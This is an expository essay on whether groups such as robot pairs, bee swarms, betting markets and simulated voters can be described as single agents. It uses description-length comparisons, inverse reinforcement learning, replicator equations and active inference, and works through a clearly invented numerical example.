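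AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a purely reactive system that is natural to describe with the intentional stance, because its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights and its goal is easy to state. Suppose that describing a Go planner takes 2,000 bits. Over the first few games, the agent description might gain 100 bits per game over a device description that has to learn each reaction separately. Its lead would stop growing at 2,000 bits, because a device description with a built-in planner would then be the better rival. This is the same objection as the one about the unlimited calculator, except that the length of the planner's description is now counted.

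Such a planner might also run for a very long time, and the speed prior's penalty for running time greatly weakens the bound. In one common version, the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, which comes to about 30 bits for a planner that takes a billion steps. In a stricter version, the penalty is one bit per step, or a billion bits for the same planner.

To account for agents' planning, which otherwise adds no penalty, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for goals, so that a 20-bit goal would count as 40 bits. This correction is rough because it depends on the goal's length, not on how much planning the goal takes. "Win at Go" is short, so doubling its penalty adds few bits, but pursuing it takes an enormous amount of calculation.

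### Two robots at a fork

The following example is invented, and its numbers are only arithmetic. It applies the same kind of scoring to a group.

Two robots, A and B, come to a fork 20 times, and each time they both choose left or right. Each robot goes left 10 times in total. They take different branches 18 times, both go left once, and both go right once.

A simple component-level description treats the robots as independent, each with its own unknown rate of going left. Encoding 20 steps with 10 lefts takes 21.9 bits, so encoding both robots' moves takes 43.8 bits. Writing the moves out in full would take 40. The description uses 3.8 more bits because it allows for a preference for one side, which the robots didn't have.

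An agent-level description treats the pair as one agent whose goal is to split up. Two of the pair's four possible joint moves achieve this goal. The pair succeeds in 18 of 20 steps, and recording which steps succeed takes 12.0 bits if the error rate is not known in advance. Recording which of the two successful or two failing moves occurred takes another bit per step, for a total of 32.0 bits.

The pair model is 11.8 bits ahead, which is odds of 3,600 to 1, or a probability of 99.97% if the two descriptions began with equal odds. This alone isn't strong evidence that the two robots form a single agent, because the pair model was compared with a model that leaves out the most obvious fact about them, which is that one robot's move depends on the other's.

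Suppose instead that A still has its own left-right rate, while B has one rate for when A goes left and another for when A goes right. A's moves take 21.9 bits, as before. B's moves take 6.8 bits in each of the two cases, or 13.6 in all. The total is 35.5 bits, and the pair model's lead shrinks to 3.5 bits, or 11 to 1.

The goal-based model's remaining lead comes from two simplifications, neither of which requires treating the robots as one agent. It assumes that the pair is equally likely to split up in either way, which saves 1.9 bits because A's rate doesn't have to be estimated. It also uses one error rate where the component model uses two, which saves the other 1.6 bits. The component model gets the same savings if A chooses with a fair coin and B does the opposite, with a single error rate. A then takes 20 bits and B takes 12.0, for a total of 32.0.

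The two models tie exactly. Both assign probability (1 − ε)/2 to each way the robots can split up and ε/2 to each way they can fail to. They therefore assign the same probability to every possible sequence of moves, so no record of the robots moving freely, however long, can favour one model over the other. Describing B as an individual agent that wants to be away from A would do equally well.

### Holding one robot in place

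An intervention can break the tie. Suppose someone holds B on the left branch for 10 steps, and A goes right every time. We score only A's moves, because B can't move.

The component model treats A's moves as fair coin flips, so each move to the right takes 1 bit to encode, and ten take 10 bits. In the pair model, the robots can split up only if A goes right. After 18 successes in 20 steps, the next success has probability 19/22, which rises a little with each further success, so ten in a row take about 1.8 bits.

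| Description | 20 free steps | 10 steps with B held |
|---|---|---|
| Independent robots | 43.8 | 7.9 |
| A has its own rate, B reacts to A | 35.5 | 7.9 |
| A is a fair coin, B does the opposite | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| B is a fair coin, A does the opposite | 32.0 | 1.8 |
| One agent that wants to split up | 32.0 | 1.8 |

The fourth description in the table swaps the robots' roles. It fits the free steps exactly as well as the others, because we can't tell from the moves which robot reacts to the other, and it predicts the intervention as well as the pair model does. If we had agreed in advance that A leads, we would need one more bit to reverse the roles. So the experiment refutes one component model but doesn't show that the pair is an agent.

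To test the swapped version, we have to hold A instead. Suppose we hold it on the left for 10 steps and B goes right every time. The swapped model then needs 10 bits to encode B's moves, while the original needs about 1.8. Across the two experiments, any model in which one robot always leads needs 10 bits for one of them. The pair model needs 35.0 bits for everything.

The component model gives the same probabilities as the pair model in all 40 steps if we add a rule that A goes where B is not when B cannot move. Naming the rule takes 3 bits if it comes from an agreed list of eight, so the component model's total is 38.0 bits, 3 more than the pair model's. If we found other circumstances in which the goal predicts the robots' moves and their rules don't, each new rule would add to that total, while the description of the goal would stay the same length.

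The component model could also avoid a separate penalty for each circumstance by using one rule for both robots: go where the other one isn't, and flip a coin if it hasn't chosen yet. If the agreed list had contained this rule from the start, the component model would have tied again. So deciding what goes on the list before seeing the data matters as much for the robots as choosing the language did for Dennett's chess player.

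Interventions can also count against describing the pair by its goal. Suppose that after the first 20 steps someone covers B's camera, and the robots split up in only 10 of the next 20. By then the pair model gives splitting up a probability of about six in seven, so it needs 45.8 bits to encode these steps. Treating each robot's moves as fair coin flips takes 40 bits, and adding the rule that B flips a coin when it can't see takes 3 more, for a total of 43. The component description is shorter here because it includes the fact that B needs to see A. We could add a model of the camera to the pair's beliefs, but that would take extra bits too.

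### Goals have to cost something

Suppose we replace the pair's modest goal with the more ambitious one of making exactly the 40 moves that the robots made. The pair then achieved its goal at every step, and the description takes only 4.4 bits, all for the unknown error rate. It is more than 27 bits shorter than any other description, but it does not help us predict the twenty-first step.

The trick works because the total left out the bits needed to specify the goal. There are 2⁴⁰ possible records of 40 moves, so picking one goal from a list with a goal for each record takes 40 bits. Including them raises the total to 44.4 bits, which is worse than writing the moves out. An agent-level model needs a list of goals fixed before anyone sees the data, a penalty for each goal based on its length, or both.

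Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem since it began. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called it degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Any observed behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, the numerical goals used in this field. The simplest is a reward that never changes. Amin and Singh explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no single experiment can rule it out, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does.

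A constant reward does little harm when we score descriptions by log loss. If all four joint moves are equally good, the goal gives each of them probability ¼, and encoding the 20 steps takes 40 bits, the same as listing the moves directly. A goal tailored to the observed moves is more dangerous, because it permits only those moves.

Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Another remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, if the environments differ enough and the agent's choices are noisy in a particular, known way, these observations can determine its reward except for an added constant. Holding each robot in turn serves the same purpose.

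But these remedies assume that we know how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They split an agent into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. We observe only the behaviour, and any reward is compatible with it, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

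One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would remove such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, and give three examples of pairs that are about as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else
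- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

All three can be built from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. A pair that matches our own judgement of what someone wants and where she goes wrong would take many more bits, because it would have to specify her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture with supporting reasons, and their results hold only for programming languages in which the basic operations are short. They also found that penalising running time, as the speed prior does, would not help, since a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself.

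Reversing both a goal and its planner gives an equally good explanation of about the same length. Our robots could be a pair that wants to stay together and reliably picks the worst way to do it. This description takes 32.0 bits for the free steps and 1.8 for the steps with B held, the same as describing them as a pair that wants to split up and is good at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice, holding a very strong poker hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his hand is better than hers. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help tell them apart, as would examining how she made her decision. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides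 a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly argues that systems that behave alike can work very differently inside, so behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether something is an agent.

This problem affects what we can conclude from a good score more than it affects the score. All these pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour, so they predict equally well and comparing their losses can't separate them. Orseau and colleagues avoided the difficulty by fixing the planner in advance. They assumed that an agent knows the shortest routes, makes mistakes at random and wants one of four balloons, so a result of "agent" supports only this particular kind of agent. If an agent made systematic mistakes, such as always trying the left-hand corridor first, this planner would predict it less well and the test might classify it as a device.

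Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people still often agree about what others want. Since behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer, they conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that don't come from observation. We presumably apply the same assumptions to groups, where we have less reason to trust them. It may be safe to assume that a person who keeps losing at cards is not trying to lose, but nobody has shown that a government or a crowd makes mistakes the way a person does.

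### Consistency instead of prediction

Some researchers have given up comparing predictions and ask a different question. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, presented their approach as an alternative to checking whether the intentional stance predicts better. They assume that we already know how a system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently read its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of the world.)

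A consistent reading assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities about some hidden state of the world, and it must meet two conditions. When an input moves the system to a new internal state, the new state's probabilities must be the ones Bayes' theorem gives when the old probabilities are updated on the input. The system's output in each state must also be the best action given that state's probabilities and some goal.

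They worked through a machine whose internal state is a single number *m* between 0 and 1, which can be read as the machine's probability that something hidden is in state 1 rather than state 2. On this reading, *m* = 0 means that the hidden thing is certainly in state 2. In their decision problem, it then moves to either state with equal probability, and the machine receives input 1 with probability ⅕ if the new state is 1 and ⅗ if it is 2. If input 1 arrives, the probability of state 1 is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, by Bayes' theorem. The machine's own update formula, 15/(6*m* + 20) − ½, also gives 0.25. The two agree for every other value of *m*, and the machine's outputs follow a policy that E. J. Sondik proved optimal in 1978, so the machine passes both checks.

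This procedure uses no rival model and ignores the machine's real surroundings. The machine's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, so they may be entirely wrong about the world. But Biehl and Virgo allow only exact Bayesian updating and optimal actions, with no error rate. If the robots' two lapses were really their own doing, "always split up" would fail as an interpretation of the pair, and we would have to find another goal under which the lapses were correct. In the predictive test, the same two lapses only worsen the score by some bits.

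In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's outward behaviour, but assume that we know how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They describe a goal together with the environment the system supposedly believes it is in. This environment sends the system inputs and sometimes produces a "success" that the system may not be able to see. Describing the system as an agent with that goal and belief is permissible if its behaviour makes the chance of at least one success in that environment as high as possible.

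McGregor and colleagues found that every system has a permissible reading. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they also prove that deterministic systems are exactly those whose behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal and environment. This is because one can always imagine an environment in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. On this reading, a thermostat believes that it must switch on at exactly 19 degrees or fail for ever. They call this in a sense a "no-go theorem" and direct it at the test of Orseau and colleagues, because it implies that agents have no special behaviour by which an observer could recognise them.

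The theorem also applies to our pair of robots. No goal can make random behaviour the only optimal behaviour, since the choices that the system randomises between must be equally good. This is why the goal of splitting up left 20 of the 32 bits unexplained. The robots achieve that goal by taking different branches, whether A goes left or right.

The theorem doesn't defeat the predictive test, because it shows that a goal always exists but not how many bits the goal takes. If a thermostat's goal is to obey its own rule or fail forever, the goal contains the whole rule, so it is at least as long as the mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues need only some behaviour that a short goal can describe in place of a long list of reactions, such as the straight run to the magenta balloon, even if a device could also behave that way. The drawback is that their answer depends on which goals are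 short, and so on the chosen language and list of goals.

The consistency approach is more informative about how attributed beliefs should change over time. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't know whether its first step succeeded. There is a 90% probability that it did, in which case the agent is now in environment X, where action A would bring another success. If the first step failed, the agent is in environment Y, where it needs action B. Only one success counts, so its choice matters only if it has failed so far, and it should choose B. It therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y, while an outside observer with the same information would give X a 90% probability. We can't assume that the beliefs which best explain a system's actions are also a good forecast of where it is, and the same caution applies to the beliefs we attribute to a company or a state.

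McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet determine which permissible readings are better or more natural. They suspect that this depends on bounded rationality, meaning the limits on an agent's memory and computation, but they have only begun to work on it. For the two robots, the framework would allow a reading in which the pair wants to split up, one in which it wants to stay together but believes that left and right are swapped for one robot, and many stranger readings. Comparing predictions at least lets us discard the readings that need too many bits. It also requires only a record of behaviour, which is often all we have for a group, since nobody knows the internal workings of a bee colony or a parliament well enough to check them state by state.

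## Bee swarms and betting markets that match a single learner

In the invented example of two robots at a fork, a model of the pair and a model of its parts gave every sequence of free moves the same probability. Researchers have proved similar equivalences for two larger groups. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* that, in a simplified model, a large swarm of house-hunting bees spreads itself over nest sites exactly as one learning program would spread its choices. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that the price in a certain kind of betting market moves exactly like the forecast of one person who updates by Bayes' theorem.

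### Copying the first dance

The bees follow a rule called the weighted voter model. At any time, each scout favours one site. At each step she gets a noisy estimate of its quality, between 0 and 1, and dances for it at a rate proportional to that estimate. She then adopts the site of the first dance she comes across, even if it is worse than her own. She learns which site the other bee is advertising but not how highly that bee rated it. Unlike the scouts in List and colleagues' model, she never finds a site unaided.

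Suppose half the scouts favour site A, with quality 0.8, and half favour site B, with quality 0.4. The A scouts dance twice as often, so two-thirds of the dances are for A. Each scout then adopts the site of the first dance she meets, whatever she favoured before, so in a large swarm the shares become 0.667 and 0.333. There are now twice as many A scouts, each dancing twice as often as a B scout, so four-fifths of the dances are for A and the shares become 0.8 and 0.2. The odds in favour of A double at every step.

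In general, if $\pi_a$ is the share of scouts at site $a$, $q_a$ is the site's average quality rating and $v$ is the average rating across the whole swarm, the new share is $\pi_a q_a / v$. The change in the share is

$$\Delta\pi_a = \frac{\pi_a}{v}\,(q_a - v)$$

A site gains scouts if it is better than the swarm's current average and loses them if it is worse. Biologists call this a replicator equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes the mix of types in a population. This version is named after John Maynard Smith.

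### A learner with the same arithmetic

A single computer program can learn to choose repeatedly between the same two sites by keeping a probability of choosing each one and adjusting it according to the rewards it receives. Such a program is called a reinforcement learner. The economist John Cross proposed a simple learning rule in 1973. After each try, the probability of the chosen option moves towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance, and that fraction equals the reward. The other probabilities shrink by the same fraction. Soma and colleagues modified the rule by dividing the reward by the learner's current average reward, $v$, and multiplying the result by a step size. They call this Maynard-Cross Learning.

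Let the step size be 1/1000 and the starting probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, so that $v$ is 0.6. Each try of A raises A's probability by 0.001 × (0.8/0.6) × 0.5, or 0.00067. Each try of B lowers it by 0.001 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.5, or 0.00033. If the program makes 1,000 tries, about 500 of each, before applying these changes, A's probability rises by 0.333 and falls by 0.167, which leaves it at 0.667. A second batch raises it to 0.8.

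The swarm's numbers match the learner's because each bee has the same expected effect as one try. Soma and colleagues calculated how many scouts a dancing bee can expect to win over from each other site. The result equals the learner's update after one try, with a step size of one divided by the number of bees. Adding up the bees' effects gives the replicator equation, as does averaging over the learner's choices. The swarm therefore matches a learner that makes as many tries at once as there are scouts.

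The match depends on these large batches. A learner that updated after every try with a step size of 1 would raise A's probability from 0.5 to an impossible 1.17 after first trying A. When the researchers simulated a learner that takes one sample at a time, they had to cap such values at 1. Their proof concerns the average update, which only an infinite swarm follows exactly.

A different copying rule gives a different learner. Suppose each scout meets another at random and switches to the other bee's site with a probability equal to that bee's reward. The swarm then matches Cross's original rule, and A's share goes from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.667. The result is therefore more specific than a general resemblance between swarms and learning, because one can calculate which learner a given copying rule produces.

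### Smaller swarms and fuller models of bees

The proof assumes a very large swarm in which every scout is equally likely to meet any other. Soma and colleagues simulated smaller swarms choosing among ten sites, with noisy quality estimates, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Every swarm became unanimous. Swarms of 500 scouts followed the equation closely and settled on the best site, but very small swarms often settled on a worse one. Scouts didn't need to hear from the whole swarm, since five neighbours were enough. With only one neighbour, a scout copies whoever is there, and quality has no effect. Real swarms of 10,000 bees have roughly 200 to 500 active scouts, so the large-swarm assumption may not be far off. But the researchers chose their settings largely arbitrarily and warn against reading the numbers as estimates for real bees.

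A small swarm can lose a good option by chance. Suppose one scout in ten favours A and the other nine favour B. By the equation, A's next share is 0.18. But if each of the ten picks a dance independently, there is a 13% chance that none of them picks A, which leaves nobody to dance for it. If 50 scouts out of 500 favour A, the chance of losing it this way is practically zero.

In the same simulations, scouts who blindly copied one another reached agreement much faster than scouts who each ran the learning rule alone. Rules that made scouts compare ratings before switching were usually faster still. Soma and colleagues suggest that real bees may skip this comparison because blind copying requires less communication and cognition.

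The weighted voter model also leaves out much of what house-hunting bees do, including the stop signals in the population model of *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*. When two sites are equally good, the replicator equation leaves their shares unchanged, so a swarm split evenly between two excellent sites would stay split. According to *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, stop signals can break such a deadlock. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* compares four kinds of inhibition among foraging bees, such as bees stopping others at the same feeder or only those at a different one, and finds that the kind of inhibition can strongly determine how the colony adapts to change. Soma and colleagues accept that their learner is an incomplete description of a real swarm.

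### A market of Kelly bettors

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A share price of 60 cents can be read as a 60% probability. Beygelzimer and colleagues assumed that every trader bets by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. If a trader gives the event a probability $p$ above the price $m$, she stakes the fraction $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of her wealth on it. If her probability is below the price, she stakes the fraction $(m-p)/m$ against it.

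Suppose two bettors each hold half the money in the market, and one thinks the event has probability 0.8 and the other 0.4. Bets for and against the event match only when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is 0.6. The first bettor stakes half of her 0.5 and gets 0.417 shares at 0.6 each. The second stakes a third of his 0.5 and gets 0.417 shares in the event not happening, at 0.4 each. If the event happens, she has 0.667 of the money and he has 0.333. If they bet again and the event happens again, they have 0.8 and 0.2, and the next price is 0.72.

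The numbers match the swarm's because the equation is the same. When the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave it and divided by the price, just as each site's share is multiplied by its quality and divided by the average quality. If we read a bettor's share of the money as the probability that she is right, the equation is also Bayes' theorem. A single forecaster who starts out thinking "the event has probability 0.8" and "the event has probability 0.4" are equally likely would move to 0.667 and 0.333 after the event happens once, and to 0.8 and 0.2 after it happens again.

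The swarm in the example always moves towards A because A is always better, but the market can move in either direction. If the event had not happened the first time, the bettors would have ended up with 0.25 and 0.75 of the money.

The price is also a mixture of the kind that Orseau and colleagues used, with money as the weights. In the example, the market gives two events in a row a probability of 0.6 × 0.667, or 0.4, which is the average of the two bettors' probabilities, 0.64 and 0.16. The market's log loss is 1.3 bits, compared with 0.6 for the more accurate bettor. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the market's total loss can exceed any bettor's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is that bettor's starting share of the money. If all bettors start with equal money, the limit is 1 bit for two bettors and 6.6 bits for a hundred. The bound holds for any number of events, even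 if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

They also simulated 100 bettors with equal money and random beliefs, between 0 and 1, about the probability of an event that happened half the time. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the frequency of the event so far. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, none of the bettors had changed their beliefs, but the distribution of money over beliefs matched the probabilities that a single forecaster with no initial opinion would have assigned to those beliefs. That distribution gives a price of (10 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 0.65, which follows the same add-one rule that encoded the 90 ones and 10 zeros in 50.6 bits.

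As with the bees, the result depends on what the members do. The proof assumes that the bettors don't try to influence the price, that the auctioneer takes no cut, and that each bettor stakes the full Kelly amount. Many real gamblers stake only part of it. When the simulated bettors staked a fifth of it, the price stayed volatile instead of settling down. It fitted a frequency in which each past event counts 4% less with every round, a figure the researchers tuned by hand. Money also stayed more evenly spread among the bettors than the single forecaster's probabilities, and its distribution wouldn't exactly match the probabilities of any forecaster of the same kind who had seen fewer events.

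### What each description has to state

Recording which of ten sites each of 500 scouts favours takes about 1,660 bits, while recording only how many scouts favour each site takes about 62. The shorter record is just as good for predicting each site's next share of scouts, because the scouts all follow the same rule and mix freely, so it doesn't matter which scouts favour which site.

But a description of the bees can leave out their identities too. It can count dancers and recruits, as the population model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* does, and give the same shares. The record is shorter because the bees are interchangeable, whether or not we call the swarm a learner.

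Describing a market of 100 bettors individually takes 100 beliefs and 100 amounts of money. The price is a single number, but it isn't enough to predict the next price. If two bettors with equal money both give the event a probability of 0.6, the price is 0.6 and stays there whatever happens. If they give it 0.8 and 0.4, the price is also 0.6, but it rises to 0.667 if the event happens. To predict the next price, a single forecaster needs 100 hypotheses and a weight for each, which is as many numbers as the bettors' description. The single-forecaster description is shorter when the money starts out evenly spread over the whole range of beliefs, because it then needs only two counts, the number of rounds so far and the number in which the event happened.

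We also can't answer some questions with the group-level models. The swarm equation doesn't predict which scout will dance next. It uses only a site's average rating, so it gives the same result whether every scout rates the site 0.6 or half rate it 0.2 and the other half 1.0. It also assumes that the scouts mix, so it can't predict what happens if the swarm splits into two clusters that rarely meet.

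Suppose that in the market, after the event has happened twice, the poorer bettor inherits money equal to 0.6 of the original total. The two bettors are now equally rich again, and the price drops from 0.72 to 0.6. Describing the market as two bettors predicts this exactly. If we describe it as one forecaster, the forecaster seems to have forgotten both events, and Bayes' theorem doesn't explain why. We could add a rule that the weights change when someone receives money, but the rule would have to mention the bettors.

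### Does the match make an agent?

Soma and colleagues conclude that a swarm can "be viewed as a single coherent agent" that learns by reinforcement, and they call it a hive mind. Copying a stranger without checking her site seems irrational for one bee, but on their account natural selection may have favoured this blind copying because it makes the colony a good learner. Beygelzimer and colleagues are more guarded and describe the market "as if" it were a single agent, although they also write that its "composite agent" computes a proper Bayesian update. Pettit holds that markets are agents only figuratively.

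One objection is that the equation applies too widely. If a dish starts with equal numbers of two strains of bacteria, and one strain quadruples every hour while the other doubles, the first strain's share goes from 0.5 to 0.667 after an hour and to 0.8 after two. Soma and colleagues define a hive mind as a population's shares together with the way they change, and by that definition the dish has a hive mind too.

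The overlap between Bayes' theorem and the replicator equation has been known since at least 2009, when *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* and *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* pointed it out. The second paper notes that Bayesian inference is a special case of the replicator equation. In a replicator equation, a type's success may depend on how common the other types are, but the support that evidence gives a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe the others. If a swarm's sites became worse as they got crowded, the swarm would still follow a replicator equation, but it would no longer match a Bayesian forecaster.

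Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, argues that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth in which the shares must add to one, and that many systems grow this way without inferring anything. He adds that the match with Bayes' theorem holds only for selection in infinite populations and fails once mutation is included. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) similarly found that the analogy, as then developed, offered little more than matching labels. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) instead takes the analogy literally, with a model in which the equation performs the Bayesian update and the mix of strategies is the prior.

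The fact that bacteria satisfy the same equation isn't enough to show that the swarm doesn't learn. An abacus and a pocket calculator work differently, but both add. Dennett would probably say that what a thing is made of doesn't matter if treating it as a learner predicts what it does. But calling something a learner also suggests that it uses what it has learned. The shares in a swarm determine where the colony will live, and a colony in a bad nest may die, whereas the shares in a dish of bacteria determine nothing for the dish. A market falls somewhere in between, because its price is a good forecast but the market as a whole does nothing with it. The swarm looks most like a single agent when it takes off together, which happens once enough scouts are at one site, but the weighted voter model leaves this step out.

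Another objection, which Ludwig makes in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, is that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only suppose that several agents brought about the solution, not that there was a further agent above them. This seems right for the market, where each bettor is trying to get rich and nobody has to care whether the price is accurate. *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity* (2012) summarises the philosopher Rob Rupert's argument that every explanation of intelligent behaviour in terms of a group mind has a rival that mentions only individual minds. The bees and bettors are about the clearest examples, since the proofs derive the group's behaviour from the members'. But because of that derivation, the individual explanation predicts shares no more accurately than the group one.

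It can also be a mistake to call a group a learner just because it ends up where a learner would. Soma and colleagues simulated 2,000 foragers choosing between two sites that get worse as they fill up. Both sites have a base quality of 0.7. Crowding lowers this by 0.1 times the share of foragers at the first site, and by 0.4 times the share at the second. About 80% of the foragers ended up at the first site. At that split, both sites are worth 0.62, so no forager gains by moving.

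In *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation*, Wilkerson (2026) got close to an equilibrium of this kind with a rule that doesn't use rewards. His 200 simulated foragers start recruiting their neighbours when they land on food and stop when the area gets crowded, without measuring how much food they get. The number of foragers at each patch was roughly proportional to the food there, and in a matched comparison the proportions were less biased than those of trained reinforcement learners, though the trained learners collected more food where it was scarce. When the food moved, the swarm found it again but never did better than before, so Wilkerson concludes that it does not learn. Someone who saw only where the foragers ended up could easily mistake the swarm for a learner.

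Even where the match is exact, the learner isn't very good. If every scout favours A and someone puts up a better box, Maynard-Cross Learning gives the new box a probability of zero, and that probability never rises, however good the box is. If we described the swarm as wanting the best nest, we would predict that it moves. So showing that a swarm is equivalent to this learner doesn't show that it will pursue a goal when circumstances change.

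Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, found a similar problem in a model of roundworms that leave chemical trails for one another. They showed that the model follows Cross's rule, although the term that replaces the reward depends on how much of the chemical is already there as well as on the food. They then simulated 100 swarms that could gather at a food site, removed its food, and made another site attractive instead. Only 13 swarms moved to the new site, because the trails kept the others at the empty one.

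Adding a minority of worms that ignored the trails solved the problem, because those worms kept exploring. Someone who thought of the swarm only as a learner could have found much the same remedy, since programmers often make a learner try a random option now and then. Soma and colleagues suggest that real bees get a similar effect from scouts that commit to a site without seeing a dance for it.

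## Simulated voters, coupled spins and a fish school fitted as one agent

Proofs show that a bee swarm can match a single learner and that a betting market can match a single forecaster. Most groups have no such proof, so a researcher who wants to treat one as an agent has to write a single-agent model and test how well it fits the group's behavior. Several recent studies have tried this, or something close to it, on simulated groups, using a framework called active inference.

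Active inference models an agent as something that reduces surprise under an internal model of the world. The internal model assigns a probability to everything the agent might sense, and the surprise of a sensation is its log loss under that model. An agent can reduce surprise by revising its beliefs or by acting so that it senses what it expects. Its preferences enter the model as expectations. For example, *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) gives each simulated fish an expectation about how far away its neighbours should be, and the fish moves when they are too close or too far away. Surprise is usually too hard to compute, so agents minimise an upper bound on it called variational free energy.

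That model of fish describes the school by its parts, which are agents, and has no term for the school as a whole. Other researchers apply active inference to groups too. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) write in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* that, in theory, any active inference agent can consist of smaller agents and belong to a larger one. The condition is that the system has a "Markov blanket", a boundary made up of what it senses and does. If we know the state of the boundary, we learn nothing more about the inside from what happens outside. But we can know that a group has such a boundary without knowing what its internal model contains.

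### Voters at a three-armed bandit

In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) looked for a group's internal model by fitting a model to its choices, as psychologists do with individuals. Their simulated group of voters plays a three-armed bandit, a slot machine with three levers, called arms. One arm gives the preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the other two each give it 20% of the time. The voters know these odds from the start, so they have nothing to learn. On each trial, every voter picks an arm and a simple program turns the votes into one choice. In the basic version, the program chooses each arm with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

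The researchers then treated the whole group as one player with the same kind of internal model as a voter. They estimated one parameter of this player, its action precision α, which sets how reliably it picks the arm it thinks best. If the player's planning gives arm $a$ the probability $p_a$, the player picks it with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{p_a^{\alpha}}{\sum_b p_b^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose planning gives the good arm a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01. With α at 0, the player picks at random. With α at 0.5, it picks the good arm 83% of the time, and with α at 1, 98% of the time. With α at 2, it picks a wrong arm about once in 5,000 trials.

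Before studying groups, Waade and colleagues checked whether they could recover α from the choices of a single player whose α they had set. They could when α was between 0 and 1. Above 1, the estimates scattered and then gathered around 2 or 4, whatever the true value was. Players with a high α almost never make a mistake, so different high values produce nearly the same choices, and the estimate mostly reflects the prior used in the fit. The researchers therefore gave voters α values between 0 and 1 in all four experiments and ran each with 4, 8, 16 and 100 voters.

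When all voters had the same α, the group had that α too, whatever its size. This had to happen because choosing an arm in proportion to its votes is the same as picking one voter at random and choosing the arm that voter voted for.

When α varied between voters, the group's α rose with their average but stayed somewhat below it. Larger groups gave more consistent values. Waade and colleagues suggest that the group's α was lower partly because more voters fell below the average than above it, and partly because raising an already high α hardly changes behaviour. The second effect appears with two voters whose α is 0.1 and 0.9. With the same planning probabilities as before, they pick the good arm 44% and 97% of the time, so the pair picks it 71% of the time. A single player who does that has an α of 0.34, below the voters' average of 0.5.

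In another experiment, the program always chose the arm with the most votes. The group's α then climbed much faster than the voters' α, and faster still in larger groups, until the method could no longer recover it. With the same planning probabilities, a voter whose α is 0.15 picks the good arm only half the time. If 100 such voters vote, the good arm gets the most votes more than 99% of the time, and a single player would need an α above 1 to pick it that often.

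Finally, the researchers gave voters different preferences, so that some wanted the outcome that the others wanted to avoid. The group's α fell sharply. The single-agent model can only describe a group that often picks the "wrong" arm as a player who makes many mistakes, even though each voter may have been choosing carefully according to their own preferences.

Waade and colleagues did not compare the single-agent model with another single-agent model or with a model of the voters. They explain that their model suits the task and is standard in the field. A comparison would be easy, because they built the voters and know exactly how the group works.

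In the experiments where the voters shared a preference, a model of the voters could not predict the group's choices better than a single-agent model. The voters don't learn, so their choice probabilities stay the same on every trial. The group therefore picks the good arm with a fixed frequency and splits its other choices evenly, as does a single player with the right α. For a group of 100 mixed voters, the component model needs 100 values of α and the single-agent model needs one, so the single-agent model should have a shorter description length.

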